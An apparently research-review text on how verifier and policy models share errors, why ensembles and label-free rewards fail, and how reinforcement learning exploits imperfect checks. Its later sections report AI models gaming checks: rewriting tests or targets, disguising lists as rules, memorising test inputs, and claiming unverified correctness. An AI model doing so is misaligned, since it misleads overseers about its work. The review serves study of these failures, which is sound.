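The errors of two models are independent if knowing that one is wrong on a question doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Suppose the policy is wrong on 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the verifier on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the questions, so the verifier shares 20% of the policy's mistakes and can catch the rest. If both are instead wrong on 18% of the questions, the verifier shares 60% of the policy's mistakes, although its accuracy is still 80%.

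Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct in the second case. If their errors are independent, about 10% of the answers they agree on are wrong. This rises to 21% when both models are wrong on 18% of the questions, so accepting only agreed answers is then no safer than using the verifier's answers alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared errors into two parts:

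both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, ρ is 0 in the first case and about 0.65 in the second. Lowering ρ from 0.65 to 0.55 would reduce the share of questions that both models get wrong by only 1.8 percentage points.

### How often models share errors

If a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures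 were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but whatever the cause, a verifier that chooses the same wrong option as the policy won't catch the error.

More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, having the same developer mattered more (6.6 points) than one model's accuracy (1.4 points).

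Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For example, two models each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ was higher for more accurate models.

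Shared errors can become rarer even as models' errors become more correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and their successors are each wrong on 10%, with a correlation of 0.6. The share of questions that both get wrong falls from 23% to 6%. But the second model is now also wrong on 64% of the questions the first gets wrong, up from 58%, so it is slightly less useful as a check on the first.

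Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

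### Whether a different model family helps

The usual precaution is to choose a verifier from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations, using two kinds of probes (simple classifiers). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the written answers of 15 models from nine developers.

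| Study | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| | False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | Correlation of errors | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| | False claims that both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |

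Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors every time, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how accurate the two models are. Shared error rates varied far more between individual pairs than between families, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

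Some pairs of models seem to make nearly independent errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlation among a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of another Claude model and another Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74. The developers' names are thus a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes, and it is better to measure their shared errors on the task itself.

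Checking whether two models make the same mistakes normally takes gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute, which pairs each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look just like correct ones. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could establish only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

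### Why the errors overlap

The most likely causes of shared mistakes are common training data, training on other models' outputs, and similar preference tuning. Most developers train on much the same web text, so all their models can learn a misconception that is common online. A model trained on another's answers can also copy its mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to limit this effect, and more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with similar tuning being a cause. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found shared failures between models with no common lineage. It suggests similar training signals and alignment methods as explanations, but its analysis can't identify the cause.

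Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on a set of estimation questions where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

### Combining several reward models

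Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came closer to isolating one cause. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, with a different seed each time, to produce five reward models.

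The 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons of summaries, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors, so some shared errors come from pretraining, and changing the fine-tuning seed doesn't remove them.

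The researchers next combined five reward models at a time, for example by averaging their scores. Using best-of-n sampling on the summary task, they measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

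The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the ensemble's errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' summaries, but it detected more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs.

Ensembles didn't prevent errors shared by all five reward models. After a chat policy was trained against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while those from policies trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The policies had shifted toward responses unlike the training data, and all five reward models made the same mistake on those responses.

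A short calculation shows why adding members has limited value. If each reward model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of n models is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n.

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.4, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.52 of a single model's, and no number of models can bring it below 0.4. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for trained policies. As the ensemble grows, the optimal policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward of all possible members, so the policy still learns any bias in that average.

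Penalising responses on which the members disagree doesn't solve this either. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which made little difference. If all five members overrate a response by 2, their scores agree and the penalty is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that detecting an error all the judges share requires an outside reference or a further assumption in addition to their scores.

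LLM judges also share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. People often disagree on these questions too, but by the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes.

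Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to any of those. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, though 17 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

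Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how well their responses to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, since texts with similar patterns compress better jointly. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The similarity measure needs no gold labels.

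### Training removes the independence

All these correlations describe fixed models, but the policy changes during training. Mistakes that the verifier rejects become rarer and those it accepts become more common, so the policy's remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the verifier shares.

Suppose 30% of the policy's responses to a prompt are wrong, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. We compare two cases in which the verifier misjudges 20% of all responses. In the first, its errors are independent of the policy's, so it accepts 20% of the wrong responses, while in the second it accepts 60% of them. The table shows results from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the verifier frozen.

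| KL penalty β | Independent at start: accuracy | Independent at start: mistakes accepted | Shared at start: accuracy | Shared at start: mistakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 29% | 73% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 65% | 78% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 90% | almost 100% | 79% | almost 100% |

Independence at the start raises the final accuracy from 79% to 90%, but by the end, the verifier accepts nearly every remaining mistake in both cases.

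Losing independence isn't harmful by itself in this example, because accuracy keeps rising. A graded reward can do more damage. If the verifier greatly overrates a rare response, that response can come to make up most of the policy's output, even though it barely affected the correlation before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss in true reward depends on the exponential of the reward error divided by β.

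Eisenstein and colleagues found that as they trained a policy against one reward model, that model's rankings of the policy's responses agreed less and less with those of other reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The policy was exploiting errors that the other models didn't share. A developer could therefore keep one verifier out of training and use it to watch for such errors, though it would miss any that it shares with the verifier used as the reward.

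### Ways to preserve a useful check

Freezing the verifier stops it from drifting towards the policy, which protects against the feedback that makes majority voting collapse. It doesn't stop the selection shown in the table, which happens even though the verifier there never changes.

Stopping training early or using a strong KL penalty preserves some independence but gives up some of the improvement. At β = 2, the verifier still rejects 71% of the mistakes in the independent case, but accuracy is 76% instead of 90%. Choosing the best stopping point requires information about the true reward, which the verifier can't provide where it makes errors.

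If three verifiers each accept 20% of wrong responses and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of wrong responses pass all three. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the benefit would be much smaller. Training would then favour the mistakes that pass all three, as it favoured lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Taking repeated votes from one model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small Qwen3 model instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

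**Retraining on new failures** is the only one of the four remedies that can correct an error all the verifiers share, but someone or something else has to identify the failures first. If a similar model labels them, it may miss the same ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots. Training on labels from people or a reliable program can remove a known error, but each round may expose another, so the developer has to keep checking.

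### The human labels inside the verifier

Like most LLM judges, an instruction-tuned verifier has usually learned from human preferences, or from a model that did. The new policy's developer collects no labels because another developer already has, so "label-free" describes only the new training run.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe learned reward models and verifiers as a way to turn human judgements into a reusable evaluator. They classify training methods by how much people must contribute during the run, and stress that the objectives, data or tools can still come from people even when that contribution is low.

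The formula for the difference between two weak models also applies to a verifier used for a likelihood reward. If preference training reaches the exact solution, it adds r / β to the verifier's log-probability for each response, apart from a constant for each prompt. Here r is the reward learned from human comparisons, and β is the strength of the KL penalty in the verifier's own training. A policy rewarded with that log-probability is therefore trained partly on r, including the raters' biases, even if its developer never collected a comparison. In the earlier flattery example, r was 0.41 higher for an answer that agreed with a user's mistake than for a correction. At β = 0.1, this raises the agreeing answer's log-probability under the verifier, and therefore its reward, by about 4.1 relative to the correction.

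Real preference training doesn't reach the exact solution, and later stages of training can change the verifier further. The calculation also doesn't apply to a verifier that has only been pretrained, though it still learns from human-written text. To find out how much a verifier's preference training contributes, a developer could train two copies of the same policy, rewarding one with the verifier's pretrained version and the other with its instruction-tuned version.

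## Rewards checked by programs, proofs or a few known answers

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without using a model to score it. In the number game Countdown, players use each given number once to write an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 8 and a target of 24, one solution is (8 − 5) × 7 + 3. There are 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers, three operations and brackets, but checking one of them takes only three calculations. The check needs no labels because the target is part of the question.

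### When checking is easier than solving

He and colleagues divide label-free rewards into intrinsic (self-referential) and external rewards. External rewards come from existing text, as when a policy is rewarded for predicting how a passage continues, or from tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a program can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points, even when finding the integral is hard. Similarly, the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find.

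He and colleagues expect external rewards to support longer training, since a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the policy improves. But policies learn to exploit the mistakes of a verifier model even when it is frozen during training. A proof checker is safer mainly because it makes almost no mistakes about whether a proof is valid. Program tests give less protection, because a more capable policy may find more ways to pass them without writing a working program.

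### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tried an external reward on Countdown, using the model rather than a program to check answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to judge whether the expression solved the puzzle, and used its verdict as the reward. For comparison, they also trained models on average log-probability, a confidence reward, and on a program's exact verdicts.

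On 1,000 other puzzles, both models did much better with self-checking than with the confidence reward. Around step 200, agreement between the self-checking rewards and the program dropped, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the check. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. The researchers conclude that self-checking resists reward hacking. But agreement anywhere near 50% would mean many wrong verdicts, so this check was much less reliable than a program.

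The result also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. Both prompts listed the rules of the puzzle, but the second also told the model not to look for its own solution, and to reject any answer that was missing or contained words instead of numbers and operators. The smaller base model learned only with the second prompt. Its instruction-tuned version learned with either, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

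He and colleagues class this reward as external, but it is also self-referential because the policy grades its own work. Unlike a confidence reward, it depends on a question with a definite answer, which the model can work out from the prompt in a few mechanical steps. Someone judging medical advice would need facts that may not be in the response, and would have to weigh risks that no list of rules covers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about open-ended judgement, and for Countdown a program would grade answers better.

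### A judge with a few known answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) bases the reward on an evaluator model's answers to general questions about a response, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator answers "Yes". With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum of their scores. Training uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

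In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both the policy and the evaluator. Its accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with gold labels. (Part of such a fast gain may come from learning to put the answer in the required box.)

When training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion. Adding three other models as evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

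The researchers then gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the prompts and declined only slightly with answers to 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems.

### Why so few answers might be enough

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. But training reinforces the model's solutions, not its verdicts, so it seems more likely that the known answers affect the policy directly. The policy can't distinguish prompts that have a known answer from those that don't, so a trick has to raise the average reward across all of them. Each known answer also checks every new response to its question, including responses that use tricks that appear only late in training.

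The form of the reward may matter too. Suppose an evaluator without a known answer assigns a formulaic wrong solution a 99% chance of being correct and an honest right one 90%. With a known answer, it assigns the wrong solution 0.1% and the right one 99%. The table shows how many prompts would need known answers to cancel the formulaic solution's advantage, assuming its use spreads equally to all prompts.

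| Reward | Trick's gain without a known answer | Trick's loss with one | Prompts that need known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.10 | 6.9 | 1.4% |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.99 | 8.3% |
| Either, divided by the group's standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The last row assumes that half the group uses the trick. A logarithm penalises a confident rejection very heavily, so a few known answers can outweigh many small gains elsewhere. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove this effect. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the 1% result may not carry over to other training methods.

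Known answers were tested only on GSM8K, with one 4-billion-parameter model. GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, and the tricks seem to have been stock phrases that work on any problem. Known answers would give less protection against a trick that works only on other kinds of questions.

Other experiments suggest that a few labels are not always enough. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) combined known answers on some problems with a judge's score on others. The known answers usually stabilised training. Occasionally, though, the policy kept exploiting the judge on the unlabelled problems, for example by submitting no code, while the rewards on the labelled problems looked reasonable. For one small model, trained on about 7,400 labelled and 9,200 unlabelled problems, the researchers added an instruction to show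 full reasoning and gave no reward to programs shorter than four lines. Such fixes sometimes caused a different failure, in which every response scored zero.

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that simply adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with a confidence reward to 1,000 labelled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. They got a larger gain by using only the unlabelled problems that behaved like the labelled ones during training. For each problem, they tracked the share of responses with the correct answer, treating the majority answer as correct where they had no label. They kept the unlabelled problems whose share changed in a similar way to that of the labelled ones.

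This raised average accuracy to 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method trained on 45,000 problems. But training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone gave 39.4%, which was already higher than the label-free result. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improves with random rewards, so the result needs repeating on other models. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies the related question of which problems to label when a developer can label only a few.

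### A check covers the specification, not the intention

An external check can be free of any model's opinions and still accept wrong answers, if it tests less than people want. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a fixed check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses it accepts, and q is the share of those that are wrong, then

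share of correct responses = p × (1 − q).

Suppose training raises the share of responses that pass the check (p) from 60% to 90%, while the share of passing responses that are wrong (q) rises from 50% to 70%. The reward rises by half, but the share of correct responses falls from 30% to 27%. That share falls whenever p × (rate of change of q) is greater than (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record. The check gives the same results whether all the accepted responses are correct or half of them are wrong, so every score, probability and gradient in the record is the same too. Detecting the errors therefore requires information from outside the check.

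They demonstrated this with a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples, 30% of which copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

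They then labelled a random quarter of the accepted answers and trained the model to avoid the errors they found. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by labelling every accepted answer. A quarter is far more than 1%, but it was the smallest share they tried. Because they planted the flaw and the examples of exploiting it, the experiment doesn't show how common such failures are.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in released models. In their puzzles, a model is given descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule that determines which ones go east, such as having a red car. The usual check tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing every eastbound train instead of stating a rule.

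GPT-5-mini gave such lists 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Across all models, 458 of 498 cases were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 sometimes made the list look like a rule. Models such as GPT-4o, which had not been trained with checkable rewards, never gave such a list, though they also differ from the GPT-5 models in other ways.

Helff and colleagues got better evidence of the cause by training two copies of the same model, one with the usual check and one with a check that first renames the trains. A real rule still passes after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. The copy trained with the usual check increasingly gave answers that passed only that check, while the other copy almost never did.

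A reward for matching the gold answer can miss faulty reasoning. Rentschler and Roberts gave a policy the correct answer with each training question, then gave it a random answer in the test. A policy trained to match gold labels had learned to argue for whatever answer it was given. They avoided this by using an evaluator to judge whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer. The policy trained this way was right over 80% of the time despite the misleading answers.

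### From an informal question to a formal one

Proof checkers have the same limitation. He et al. cite AlphaProof, a system trained on millions of mathematics problems that software had translated into the formal language Lean. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem.

A formal translation of a problem about a number between 0 and 1 might mistakenly require the number to be both below 0 and above 1. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows from the assumptions. A policy can then earn the full reward by pointing out the contradiction, without doing any of the intended mathematics. If the assumptions are consistent but the translated statement is false, no proof exists, and the policy wastes effort but learns nothing wrong.

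Faulty translations could do damage out of proportion to their number. Every translation with contradictory assumptions rewards the policy for searching the assumptions for a contradiction, so these errors would push the policy in the same direction. To find them, a person or another system has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

### When the policy can reach the check

Even an exact specification gives little protection if the policy can change it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the Countdown game into two program files, one with the puzzle and one with the test. The model could solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it could reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The researchers measured the true reward by checking each answer against the original puzzle.

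Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Only about 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but that was enough for two of the models to cheat in over 96% of their answers after reinforcement learning, although a Llama model hardly cheated at all. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to select training data, but the cheating solutions passed too.

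A check can also contain ordinary programming errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a checker that accepts a program's printed output as evidence that the program is correct. It proposes testing the checker on many unusual inputs before training.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) defends training with imperfect checks. Random errors tend to cancel across many prompts, but the errors in these experiments were systematic, because the same trick worked repeatedly.

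### What a program can and cannot check

An exact check works best when the specification covers everything people want, as with a puzzle, a calculation or a correctly formalised theorem. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents among the tasks that lack such a check. These tasks can have several good outcomes, and the best one may depend on the context, people's preferences or effects that appear much later.

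A program can check the arithmetic in pension advice, but not whether the advice suits someone who may soon need the money.

A program can measure only some features of style. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator each solution's length and asked whether it was between 200 and 500 characters. This nearly halved the solutions' length without a significant loss of accuracy, but the length check couldn't establish that they were clearer.

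Replacing an exact check with a partial one can reintroduce reward hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact check of faithfulness in seven ways and trained a policy on each version. With one weakened check, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its answers. The test had only 96 cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

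Honesty is hard to check even in programming. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model says the program is faulty and gives an input on which it fails, a test can confirm this. No set of tests can confirm that a program is correct, so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault. Suppose the tests miss a program's fault, but the model could find a failing input 40% of the time. Trying to find one earns an average reward of 0.4, while calling the program correct always earns 1. On such programs, training favours a confident false claim that the model has not verified.

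Long projects have too many parts for tests to cover every combination. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or filtering in a database. Hidden tests combined these features, as real users would.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

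The researchers count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent can also fail a hidden test through an honest mistake. More capable models may have had smaller gaps because they make fewer such mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity by using programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Leading models often passed them anyway, and the stronger models generally cheated more. The two results are compatible because greater skill can help a model solve ordinary tasks honestly, but can only help it cheat when no honest solution exists.
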